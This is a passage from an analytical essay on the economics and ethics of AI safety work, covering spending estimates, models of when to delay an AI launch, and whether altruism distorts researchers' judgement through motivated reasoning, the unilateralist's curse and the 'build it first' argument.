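Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on biosecurity and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. By their valuation, the $10 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the decade's risk by only about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion could lower the century's risk by one in 100,000.

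The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But if the true figure is below about 0.06 points, the package fails a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check the estimate against.

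The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, he models how much a society should spend to make AI safer. The average across his simulations is more than 8% of GDP, compared with the roughly 4% he estimates the United States spent on limiting deaths from Covid-19. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Even modest altruism towards future generations makes the optimal share substantially higher.

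Shulman and Thornley do not think governments should go much further for the sake of future people. A policy that treated the non-existence of future people as an overwhelming loss might pay researchers to stay out of dangerous fields, build sealed underground colonies, and cut Social Security to fund this. Voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley also think it would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones have less risk left to remove. In their example, the risk from engineered pathogens is 1%, and each of two measures would halve it. The first measure adopted removes half a percentage point of risk, and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

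Shulman and Thornley make an exception for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, so people would not pay for them out of self-interest. The two suggest that governments should fund refuges up to the amount citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. At $5 a year from each American, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. One can also think that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it involves without thinking that preventing it justifies any sacrifice, however large. This view lies between theirs and the extreme policy they reject.

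### Wanting safety and supplying it

A citizen can want the government to spend $400 billion on her safety without doing anything about it herself. If other people make AI safe, she benefits whether or not she helped, and if they fail, her help would almost certainly not have saved her. Economists call this the free-rider problem. As Shulman and Thornley put it, a safer world is in many people's self-interest but "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest."

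The gap between what safety work is worth to a researcher and what it is worth to the country is very large. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a researcher whose career costs $10 million has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million, so a one-in-ten-million cut in her own risk of death is worth $1.18 to her. The same cut for all 330 million Americans is worth about $390 million. That is far more than her career costs, but a purely selfish person would have almost no reason to do the work for her share of the benefit.

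Counting the benefit to people she loves adds little. If she cares about ten of them as much as herself, the total rises to about $13. To justify giving up $100,000 in pay, she would have to care that much about roughly 85,000 people. She might value her life more highly because she expects superintelligence to make it very long, but even at a hundred times the official figure, the benefit to her alone is only $118.

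AISafetyIsNotLongtermist agrees that, judged by his own expected benefit, he should not work on AI safety, because one person's effect is minuscule. He compares the work to working on climate change. He does it because of what it could achieve for everyone.

Defenders of self-interest can answer that society does not rely on volunteers to build bridges. Taxes make everyone contribute, and salaries attract engineers whether or not they care about the people who will drive across. Likewise, selfish people will do safety research if a government or company pays well for it. But someone has to get the money approved, and according to Shulman and Thornley, politicians have little incentive to try while most voters know little about the danger. They think people willing to make sacrifices for others have to push for the funding, and that longtermists suit the role.

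An executive who decides whether to launch a system is in a different position, because his decision alone could change everyone's risk, including his own. If holding back would cut his risk of death from the launch by one percentage point, that is worth $118,000 to him at $11.8 million per life. A rich man would pay more than the average American to avoid that risk, but his shares in the company may be worth billions. Bostrom also notes that participants in a successful launch may gain an outsized share of the profit and glory. His self-interest is therefore a worse guide to safety than the public's.

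The free-rider problem is a good reason to have some altruists in the field, but not a reason for them to be longtermists in particular. A one-in-ten-million chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 800 lives saved in expectation, which is reason enough to act for someone who cares about strangers alive today.

### Whether to wait a year

So far, selfish people and altruists have both wanted a lower risk but differed in how much they would do to get it. When safety takes time, they may want different things.

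Suppose a company can launch a superintelligence now, with a probability *p* of killing everyone, or wait a year, which lowers that probability by *d*. Someone deciding which to prefer has a probability *m* of dying of something else during the year. A simple model assumes that:

- a successful launch ends ageing at once and gives her a life so long that one more ordinary year beforehand hardly counts;
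- she will take any gamble that raises her expected lifespan;
- no rival launches while the company waits.

If the company launches now, her chance of the long life is 1 − *p*. If it waits, she has to survive the year and then the launch, so her chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better for her when

*d* > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*).

The table shows how large the cut in risk has to be when *p* is 20%. The numbers are illustrative, and the ages are rough averages for rich countries.

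| Whose survival counts | Yearly chance of losing it while waiting | Cut in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Herself, aged about 25 | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Herself, aged about 60 | 1% | 0.8 points |
| Herself, aged about 80 | 5% | 4.2 points |
| Everyone now alive | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| All future generations | 0.03% | 0.02 points |

The row for everyone now alive uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. For someone who counts all future generations, those deaths are terrible but small compared with the whole future. A year's wait puts that future at risk only if some other disaster destroys humanity in the meantime, and Ord's estimates for pandemics and nuclear war imply a chance of about 0.03% a year. The delay otherwise loses almost none of the future's value, as Bostrom argued in 2003. So this altruist will accept a year's delay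 for a cut in risk about 30 times smaller than a selfish 60-year-old needs.

Bostrom's 2026 paper calculates the best launch date for people now alive if the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. If mortality is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and the risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). He sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at one in 1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it halves every year, the best wait is about two and a half years, because each year of waiting reduces the risk so much. If it falls by only 1% a year, immediate launch is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. For example, if it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the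 best wait is more than nine years.

His mortality figure makes people look more impatient than they should be. The 2.5% comes from an average remaining life of 40 years, but only about 0.75% of people die in any one year, because most people are not old. With 0.75% in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the answer is clearly years, not months. Someone who counts everyone now alive should therefore be willing to wait a year to reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, whereas at 2.5% mortality she would launch.

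How much AI would extend life matters as much as the death rate. Suppose, with mortality back at 2.5%, that a successful launch would extend average remaining life only from 40 years to 60. The best wait under the formula is then almost eleven years instead of eight months. Jones (2024) finds the same sensitivity in *The AI Dilemma*, which studies how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he explains that if AI also halved mortality, the risk cautious people would accept would jump from 4% to 25% or more. A selfish person therefore has reason to gamble on AI if she expects it to cure ageing, but should be very careful if she expects only better films and cheaper cars.

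Most people are also less willing to gamble than the simple model assumes. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added. When he allows for this, the best delays grow longer but the general pattern stays the same. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to override them on the grounds that they have misjudged their own interests. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom's paper for never mentioning consent.

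Bostrom favours developing a powerful system quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. In his more detailed models, safety research goes fastest once such a system exists and researchers can test it directly. He warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. These dangers matter to altruists of every kind, because a badly designed pause might not lower the risk at all. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper expects people to quote it as a general case for acceleration, despite its qualifications.

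### Present people and future people

In the table, the row for everyone now alive falls between the rows for the 25-year-old and the 60-year-old. Someone who cares about all living people as much as about herself will therefore make much the same choice as a selfish middle-aged person, and only an altruist who counts future generations will choose differently.

The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes the conflict as one between selfishness and altruism. It imagines a 55-year-old who can have a superintelligence now, with a 50% risk of extinction, or wait 70 years for one with a 1% risk. He will probably be dead in 70 years, so he may prefer to take the 50% risk now, which the post calls abhorrent from an altruistic point of view. A commenter replied that the divide is between longtermists and everyone else. The model supports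 the commenter when the wait is 70 years. Nearly every adult now alive would die in that time, so an altruist who counted only present people might also take the 50% risk. But if the 1% risk were available in ten years, she would wait, and so would the 55-year-old if he understood his chances.

Ordinary concern for family does little to change this. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier launch for hers. Bostrom guesses that the two roughly cancel out. Caring most about the worst-off among living people tends to favour speed, because sick, old or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. A selfish, healthy young engineer could therefore want a longer delay than a colleague devoted to the world's poor.

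This means that a laboratory could hire only people who sincerely love humanity and still launch too early by longtermist standards. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. He warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer who will launch as soon as the risk is below 50% would hold back a system with a 60% chance of killing everyone. If a new technique cut that chance to 40%, he would launch, and the risk from his system would rise from zero to 40%.

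### Whether utilitarian altruism favours delay

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that if AI wiped out humanity, everything of value in the future would be lost. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, denies that a utilitarian can take this for granted. A large asteroid strike might leave no civilisation at all, but AIs that replaced us would presumably build one. If they were conscious, or had preferences that could be satisfied or frustrated, a utilitarian should count their welfare as much as ours. Barnett suspects that many effective altruists who want to delay AI care about the survival of the human species for its own sake, which is not a utilitarian concern.

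Without the astronomical loss, the choice depends mostly on the effect on people now alive, and Barnett thinks that this often favours speed. He imagines a ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people would die in those years, roughly 8% of the world's population, and earlier medical advances might have saved many of them. An opponent who expected a pause to remove more than one percentage point of risk each year replied that pausing would then be better. In the simple model, both conclusions follow from their assumptions. With a 2% risk, a year's wait has to remove about 0.8 percentage points to benefit people now alive, and Barnett's pause removes 0.1 a year.

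The more important disagreement is about what the AIs' future would be worth. One reply is that AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could contain no welfare at all. Barnett answers that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, and so may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Another reply is that AIs would not care about the things that make our lives good, whereas future humans, though different from us, will inherit much of our culture and biology. Barnett points out that AIs will learn from human writing and may pick up many human concepts of value. He adds that most humans do not act as utilitarians themselves, since they want wealth and comfort for their own families and do not try to fill the universe with happy beings.

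His argument works only if the AIs' future would be very nearly as good as ours. If it would be worth half as much, then on the numbers in the table, a longtermist should still wait a year to cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If it would be worth 90% as much, she should wait a year for a cut of 0.3 points. She becomes as impatient as the selfish 60-year-old only at about 96%.

Barnett could say that we have no idea whether the AIs' future would be better or worse than ours, so we should expect the two to be equally good on average. The best answer is that waiting keeps both possibilities open. If humanity survives and later learns that AIs can have wonderful lives, it can still create them, but people killed by an AI cannot reconsider. This answer assumes that humanity would use the option well, which Barnett has reason to doubt, given how people treat the animals they breed for food.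 Even so, waiting seems better because people could still correct their choice.

Barnett thinks research on making AI safe is worthwhile, because AIs that share human preferences would be much better for the people alive when they are built, but he objects to delaying AI. A utilitarian who agreed with him could still work in AI safety for the sake of living people, and would want to run the same tests as a colleague who worries about the next million years. They would disagree if the colleague wanted to delay for another year after the tests were finished.

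## The objection that altruism distorts judgement

Critics question the assumption, usually made by advocates of altruism in AI safety, that a researcher who cares about others can judge the risks as well as anyone else. They think that someone who badly wants to do good will tend to believe that her own project does good, will bend rules for the people she wants to help, and will act alone when she should have waited for her colleagues. If they are right, an altruist could, with a clear conscience, do more damage than someone who only wants to keep her job.

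### Reasoning inside a shared cause

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. In 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, argued that it was probably common in effective altruism, his own movement. He cited the account of a consultant whom a start-up had paid to estimate whether its new medical device was worth the cost. The start-up applied no pressure, but when the consultant reread the resulting paper about a decade later, almost every step tilted slightly towards the device. Neither the consultant nor the peer reviewers had noticed at the time, because each estimate was reasonable on its own.

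Small biases in estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied. If a result is the product of ten numbers and each is 10% too high, the result is 2.6 times too high. Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety multiplies estimates in this way, and none of them can be checked against experience. Zhang thought motivated reasoning most likely where people have ideological reasons to expect a certain answer and rarely find out that they were wrong, and both conditions hold in longtermist work.

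A group can also be biased even when every member reasons well. Suppose 100 people estimate how dangerous AI is, with honest errors in both directions, and the ten with the highest estimates take jobs in AI safety. Their average estimate will be about 1.7 standard deviations too high. Companies that build AI likewise attract people who think the danger is small, so neither group is a fair sample.

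Selection also affects the published arguments. People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to write articles, found organisations and answer critics, while people who think the danger is negligible have a reason to work on something else. A student who reads both sides will probably find the worried side's arguments more careful, and would do so even if the danger were small. The gap narrows once companies begin to fear regulation and pay people to argue the opposite.

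Zhang looked for signs of bias in the movement's own estimates. He reasoned that if it was common, outside reviewers would find errors that mostly flattered the organisation under review. He gave several examples:

- 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, had counted the career changes it brought about. When a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy questioned some of the people behind the most important changes, several gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed.
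- Giving What We Can had valued future donations with a discount rate of 3.5% a year, when other organisations in the movement were using something like 10–20%. At 3.5%, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $71 today. At 15% it is worth $25.
- Members of the movement quickly embraced Giving Green, a new service that recommended climate charities. A later critic could not agree with any of the original recommendations he investigated.

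Zhang called the argument "half-baked at best". He had picked examples that fitted it, which is the fault he was describing, and he claimed only that they were consistent with widespread bias. In the discussion that followed, he clarified that there was strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in the movement and some probability that it was common.

He also pointed out that unbiased people would make similar errors. If an organisation estimates the value of 20 projects and picks the two it rates highest, it will tend to pick projects it has overrated, so later reviews will usually lower the figures. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. To separate it from motivated reasoning, one would have to look at the estimates for rejected projects, or at whether staff correct their figures fully when new evidence comes in.

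Some evidence points the other way. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to many people in the movement, decided that its early courses achieved little and dropped much of the curriculum. Someone at Open Philanthropy told Zhang in reply that whenever they examined a proposed AI project, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. These cases are also hand-picked. Zhang said the proper test would be to check a representative sample of the movement's estimates, which nobody in the exchange had done.

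### Sympathy and fairness

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) tested in the laboratory whether concern for one person leads people to treat others unfairly. In the first of two experiments, participants acted as supervisors and assigned two workers to two tasks, one task much more pleasant than the other. Most participants who felt no special empathy used a fair method such as tossing a coin. Participants whom the researchers led to feel empathy for one worker were more likely to simply give that worker the better task.

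The second experiment concerned Sheri Summers, a fictional child with a terminal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. The researchers told some participants to listen objectively to an interview with her and others to imagine how she felt. Participants could then move her into a group that would get help at once, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

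Participants in the first experiment who favoured their worker agreed with everyone else that this was less fair and less moral. They knew what was fair and did something else, whereas Zhang's consultant was self-deceived about the device. If a manager who protects a struggling friend is like these participants, better arguments about fairness will not help.

The experiments are thirty years old and had only tens of participants in each condition, but psychologists still rely on them. Decety (2021) cites them for the claim that partiality towards one individual can clash with justice for all, and adds that people feel empathy less readily for members of a group than for one identifiable victim. This limits what the experiments imply about AI safety. The children ahead of Sheri on the list were statistics to the participants, as future generations are to a researcher. A researcher who gives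 everyone equal weight would have left Sheri in her place on the list. The experiments are therefore evidence against acting on sympathy for whoever is nearest, which might be a colleague, and they give some support to impartial altruism.

Sympathy for a colleague can do harm, because safety work depends on frank criticism. Lupoli et al. (2017) asked participants to give feedback to the writer of a poor essay. Those led to feel compassion for the writer told more kind lies about the essay. In a second study, people who were more compassionate by temperament also told more of these lies. A senior researcher who reads a nervous newcomer's flawed evaluation of a dangerous model faces the same temptation, and a kind lie could leave the flaw in place.

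### Lying for others

People also lie for their partners. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 34 manuscripts in which nearly 11,000 participants could lie as a group for money without risk of punishment. In the most common game, one partner privately rolls a die and reports the number, and the other then does the same. If the numbers match, both partners earn money, and higher numbers earn more. Pairs reported a double six in 28% of rounds, compared with the roughly 3% expected from honest reporting.

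On a scale where 0% is honesty and 100% is lying as much as possible, the average across all the experiments was about 36%. Lying spread between partners. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed a match every time, compared with 26% when the first player was less brazen. One experiment first sorted people by whether they tended to follow or break rules. Pairs of rule-followers averaged 16% on the scale, and pairs of rule-breakers averaged 41%.

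Leib and colleagues think people lie partly to benefit their partners. But the liars usually profited too, so greed would explain much of the result. One finding separates loyalty to the group from concern for outsiders. Groups scored about 17 points lower on dishonesty when the money came from other participants or a charity rather than only from the experimenters' budget, though the effect was clear only in games where partners reported at the same time. A safety team that hides a failed test to protect its members would be taking something from the public, and a member who cares about the public has a reason to refuse.

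Experiments in which lying benefits a charity are more relevant. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, some participants' rolls also produced a donation to a charity of their choice, at no cost to themselves. The researchers detected no cheating without the donation, but cheating was significantly higher with it. The cheats still earned money for themselves, so the charity may have given them an excuse to take money they wanted anyway. An AI executive could similarly excuse the pursuit of profit by saying that it pays for safety research.

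*Cheating to benefit others* (Thielmann, 2023) compared lies that benefited the liar, another participant or a needy recipient such as a charity, in two online studies with about 1,500 people in total. People who scored high on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity and fairness, mostly stayed honest even when lying would have helped a good cause. People who scored low tended to lie regardless of who benefited. If this is right, an employer who fears lies told for a good cause should worry less about how much a candidate cares for humanity than about whether she tells the truth when doing so is to her disadvantage.

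Research on dishonesty has suffered from suspect data, and possibly from dishonesty by researchers. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles covered by an earlier review. He estimated that only 38% of the studies with significant results would produce one again if other researchers repeated them exactly. Among the 61 articles with more than one result, 11 had findings that were too uniform to be credible. He stresses that these findings can't be used to judge any single article. He also selected the results by hand, though his conclusions held up when he replaced a quarter of the results with simulated ones from sound studies.

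That review mostly covered people who lie alone, so Bartoš's figures do not apply directly to the studies that Leib and colleagues collected. They obtained the raw data for nearly all their manuscripts and found no difference between published and unpublished results. Francesca Gino co-wrote two of the papers they included, which account for about 760 of the participants. Journals have retracted other papers of hers because of concerns about their data, though she denies falsifying any. The larger of the two included papers found unusually little lying, so leaving both out would slightly raise the average amount of lying.

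However, the average may not mean much. Data Colada, a blog where three researchers scrutinise published studies, objected that the earlier review had combined experiments too different to compare, and Leib and colleagues adapted that review's measure. Even among experiments where partners reported in turn, the averages ranged from 10% to 73%. It is reasonable to conclude that many people will lie with and for a partner when nobody can catch them, but the 36% is not a reliable basis for predicting what an AI safety team would do.

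### Conviction and procedure

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have studied people who see a political issue as a matter of right and wrong. These people tend to judge a court's or agency's decision on that issue by its outcome. They regard the decision as fair if they think it morally right, and a proper procedure does little to reconcile them to a decision they think wrong. People without a strong moral conviction on the issue give more weight to how the court or agency reached its decision.

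Review boards may fail to keep altruists in check, because a researcher who is certain that publication would save lives might accept a board's authority only while it agrees with her. Much of the evidence for this comes from surveys and imagined cases, so it shows how people judge procedures more than whether they break them. Moral conviction is also distinct from altruism. A researcher who thinks she has an absolute duty to warn the public has at least as strong a conviction as one who wants to help it, so replacing altruists with people who act from duty would not obviously make a laboratory's procedures safer.

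### The unilateralist's curse

Altruists can collectively do harm even if none of them is biased, partial or dishonest. Suppose ten researchers have each discovered a cheap way to remove the safety training from AI models. Publishing would be harmful, with a value of −1 on some scale, but none of them knows this. Each estimates the value independently, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and will publish if her estimate is above zero.

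Each of the ten researchers publishes only if her estimate is too high by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so at least one publishes about 82% of the time. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

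The obvious remedy is to let the group decide together. This works very well if the researchers' errors are independent, but less well if they share a bias, as they might if they all read the same blogs and work for the same cause. The table gives the chance of publication if every researcher overestimates the value of publishing by the same amount, on top of her own random error.

| Shared overestimate | One researcher decides alone | Any of ten can publish | Six of ten must agree |
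|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 82% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 97% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 38% |

A vote among unbiased researchers almost never approves the harmful publication. When the researchers share an overestimate of 1, the vote approves it more than a third of the time, which is worse than one unbiased researcher deciding alone. How well a review board protects an AI laboratory from the curse therefore depends partly on whether it includes people who do not share the staff's hopes.

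A researcher can allow for the curse without calling a vote. An experienced bidder in an auction knows that the winner is often the person who most overrated the prize, so she bids less than her own estimate. Similarly, each of the ten researchers could publish only if her estimate were above about 1.1, instead of above zero. The chance that at least one of them published would then fall from 82% to 16%, the same as for a single researcher. But if publication were worth +1 instead of −1, at least one of the ten would still publish more than 99% of the time under the higher threshold.

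Bostrom and his colleagues suggest a general principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer somewhat to what the rest of the group thinks or does. If nine competent colleagues know about the method and have not published it, that is evidence against publishing, though it is weaker evidence if they are silent because their contracts forbid them to speak.

The curse also works in reverse. If any of the ten could block publication, an act worth +1 would go ahead only when all of them favoured it, which is 18% of the time. A laboratory that lets every cautious employee veto every project will lose a good deal of useful work. That loss may be acceptable when the act is irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous method.

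The unilateralist's curse also affects selfish people. If ten companies each hope to profit from a risky product, the most optimistic one will launch it even if the others hold back. But pay and status usually keep an employee within her employer's rules, while someone who acts for the good of humanity may feel entitled to break them. An altruist's motive for acting does not depend on anybody's permission, so the curse is a particular danger for altruists who work alone.

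### "We must build it first"

Several leading AI companies began with a version of the same argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They helped found OpenAI that year, and Musk's lawsuit against the company later made the email public. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, gives a similar explanation in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, describing its work as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier."

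The argument can be sound. Suppose that a rival will build a powerful system with a probability *b* of catastrophe. A more careful laboratory could enter the race, and if it won, the probability would be *a*. It would win with probability *w*, but its entry would also add *s* to the risk, for instance because everyone would hurry more. Entering the race lowers the overall risk if

*w*(*b* − *a*) > *s*.

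A founder might estimate that her laboratory has a 50% chance of winning the race and that, if it won, she would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Her entry would then reduce the expected risk by 7.5 percentage points, so she should enter even if this adds two points by speeding up the race. A sceptic might give her a 20% chance of winning and think she would cut the risk only from 15% to 12%. On those estimates, her entry reduces the expected risk by 0.6 points but still adds two by speeding up the race, so it makes the world more dangerous.

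A laboratory can also help without winning. It may publish safety research that its rivals use, or show regulators that a precaution is affordable, and these benefits make *s* smaller or even negative. But its existence may also weaken attempts to stop the race, because each new company adds investors and employees who would lose from a ban. "Coming regardless" is a prediction about what governments and rivals will do, and the company that makes it helps decide, by its own behaviour, whether it comes true.

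The founder is badly placed to judge almost every number in the formula. She has to estimate how careful she will be compared with rivals whose plans she cannot see, and how careful she will remain when investors want a return. Most people think well of their own character. She may also become rich and famous and do fascinating work if she enters, and staying out means giving all this up for a benefit that nobody will ever be able to measure. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges part of this problem when it says that the company must be willing to give up commercial success when its mission requires it, "despite serious incentives to the contrary."

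The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If ten people each consider whether they would develop AI more responsibly than their rivals, those with the highest opinion of themselves will start companies. Each company then becomes one of the less responsible rivals that someone else cites as a reason to start another. OpenAI was meant to be the alternative to Google, and a few years later Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Both groups of founders may have been right, but the argument would have felt just as convincing if they had been wrong.

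People can also forget to reconsider an altruistic argument when the facts change. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

Rotblat's example suggests some ways to tell whether a company holds the argument sincerely. Its leaders can say in advance what would make them stop, and let outsiders check whether it has happened. They can support rules that would bind their own company as well as its rivals. They can also say what they would do if a responsible rival got ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building advanced AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A founder who cares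 only that AI turns out well should find such a promise easy to make, but she will find it hard to keep because she will have to decide whether her closest competitor counts as safety-conscious.

### Maximisation and Bankman-Fried

In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, warned other effective altruists that maximising anything is dangerous. Someone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which he considered a terrible idea unless she is very sure she has chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible, but he thought none of them really knew what that meant. He believed the movement mostly avoided the danger because its members were moderate people with many other, ordinary values. This defends the members more than the idea of maximising good, since on his account they behave well because they don't follow it fully.

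FTX collapsed two months later. Earlier that year, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the existing one. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take it and would be willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is roughly one in 840. Bankman-Fried seemed to think this was a sensible policy, although Greaves and MacAskill worry about gambles of this kind.

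Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud followed a similar pattern. His trading firm, Alameda Research, took billions of dollars that customers had deposited at FTX and spent it on investments, loans, donations and political contributions. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. If she described him accurately, he had rejected the ordinary restraints that Karnofsky was counting on.

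But it is hard to tell what part altruism played. Bankman-Fried wanted money and influence, and a purely selfish man could have committed the same fraud to get them. In messages to a journalist just after the collapse, he agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, though he later said that she had misunderstood him. If it was a front, his case is an example of someone exploiting altruists, and we can learn little from it about how altruism affects judgement. Other cryptocurrency executives who never claimed to be effective altruists also went to prison in the same period, including Alex Mashinsky, the founder of the lender Celsius.

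The case does show that public devotion to a good cause is no evidence of honesty. It also fits Zhang's worry about communities with a shared purpose. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that several people who left Alameda in 2018 had warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried's behaviour. Those leaders went on praising him and accepting his money. But the people who warned them were also effective altruists, so caring about the cause did not stop them from seeing what was wrong with him.

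We cannot infer from one case how often altruism leads to fraud, or whether it does so more often than greed. But the case does give the movement's members a reason to want firm rules against lying and stealing, and not to reconsider them whenever a calculation favours breaking them. A person who has persuaded himself that a theft will save a million lives is much more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception.

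### Compared with which motive?

Defenders of altruism can point out that money and status distort judgement too. Zhang's best example involves no altruism, only a consultant who wanted to please a client. Reviews of drug trials have found that manufacturer-funded trials tend to reach more favourable conclusions about the drug. An AI company employee who owns shares in the company has a personal reason to believe that the next model is safe to release. If the company replaced its altruists with people who work only for money, it would exchange one bias for another, and the new one would usually favour release.

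Altruistic and financial biases may point in opposite directions. A safety researcher whose career and friendships depend on AI being dangerous will be slow to conclude that it is safe, and a shareholder will have the opposite bias. A company that includes both may make better decisions than a company with only one, provided that they argue in front of someone who can overrule them. This does not work if the same person has both biases. A laboratory founder who thinks that her company must win to save the world has both altruistic and financial reasons to believe this.

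A second reply is that an altruist has a reason to care whether her beliefs are true. If she wants people to be safe and her safety test doesn't work, she has failed by her own standard, whereas an employee who wants a bonus gets it as long as her manager believes the test works. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible has to compare very different projects, often with distant effects, so she needs accurate beliefs even more than someone with a modest local aim.

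Altruists do seem to have a reason to want the truth, but this doesn't make them able to find it. Parents of a sick child badly want accurate information and can still fall for quack cures. Altruism is also easily mixed with a wish to be the person who helped. A researcher who wants the world to be safe should be glad to learn that somebody else has solved her problem, or that it was never serious. If she is disappointed, part of her motive was about herself, and that part gives her a reason to avoid the evidence. Financial self-interest sometimes corrects judgement better, because a trader who fools himself about a share price soon loses money. But a safety researcher's salary rarely depends on whether her claims turn out to be true in twenty years, so self-interest does little to correct her either.

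Settling this question would require comparing people with different motives on the same task, where the right answer is known. Researchers could plant hidden faults in some AI models and ask professional evaluators to decide which models are safe. One group would earn a bonus for each model they passed. A second group would earn the same bonus for a charity of its choice, and a third would get a flat fee. If the charity group missed more faults than the flat-fee group, a good cause would have distorted their judgement. Comparing the charity group with the first group would show whether personal gain distorts it more. The researchers should also measure beforehand how much the evaluators care about AI safety, because a chosen charity is a poor substitute for a cause to which someone has devoted their career.

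The experiments on dice and waiting lists are very different from safety evaluation, and field studies of honesty among officials are only somewhat more similar. A study comparing altruistic evaluators with others should measure errors of judgement and also how many extra tests each evaluator runs when she thinks no one is watching, because most of the argument for altruism concerns work that nobody checks. An altruist who is 10% too optimistic about her own methods but runs the awkward follow-up test may find more faults than an unbiased colleague who skips it.

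## The objection that altruists can be exploited

An altruist with sound judgement can still waste years of work, or do harm, if someone else supplies the facts she relies on. If an employer knows that a researcher wants to make humanity safer, he may only have to tell her that the job does so, whereas he would have to pay a researcher who wanted money.

*The Exploitation of Work* (Berkey, 2016) describes the standard view that exploiting someone involves taking advantage of their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Poor workers are vulnerable because they need a wage at once, and altruists because they will make sacrifices for other people without being able to check whether those sacrifices help.

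The lowest wage an altruistic researcher will accept is what she could earn elsewhere minus the dollar value she places on the good she expects the job to do. Her employer usually knows more than she does about what the job achieves, so he can strongly influence her estimate of that good, and he saves money by raising it. If she could earn $400,000 a year elsewhere and he persuades her that the job does good worth $150,000 a year to her, he can hire her for $250,000. If he is wrong or lying, she loses $150,000 a year and the world loses whatever else she would have done. A selfish researcher with the same alternative would have refused that wage, whatever the employer said about the job's benefit to others.

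Even if the employer tells the truth, it matters what happens to the money he saves. A charity might use it to hire another tester. In a profitable company it may go to the shareholders, and then an altruist should ask for full pay and give the difference away. If malaria nets save one life for every $4,000 spent, $150,000 would save about 37 people. Caring about others is therefore a poor reason to accept low pay from a company that can afford more.

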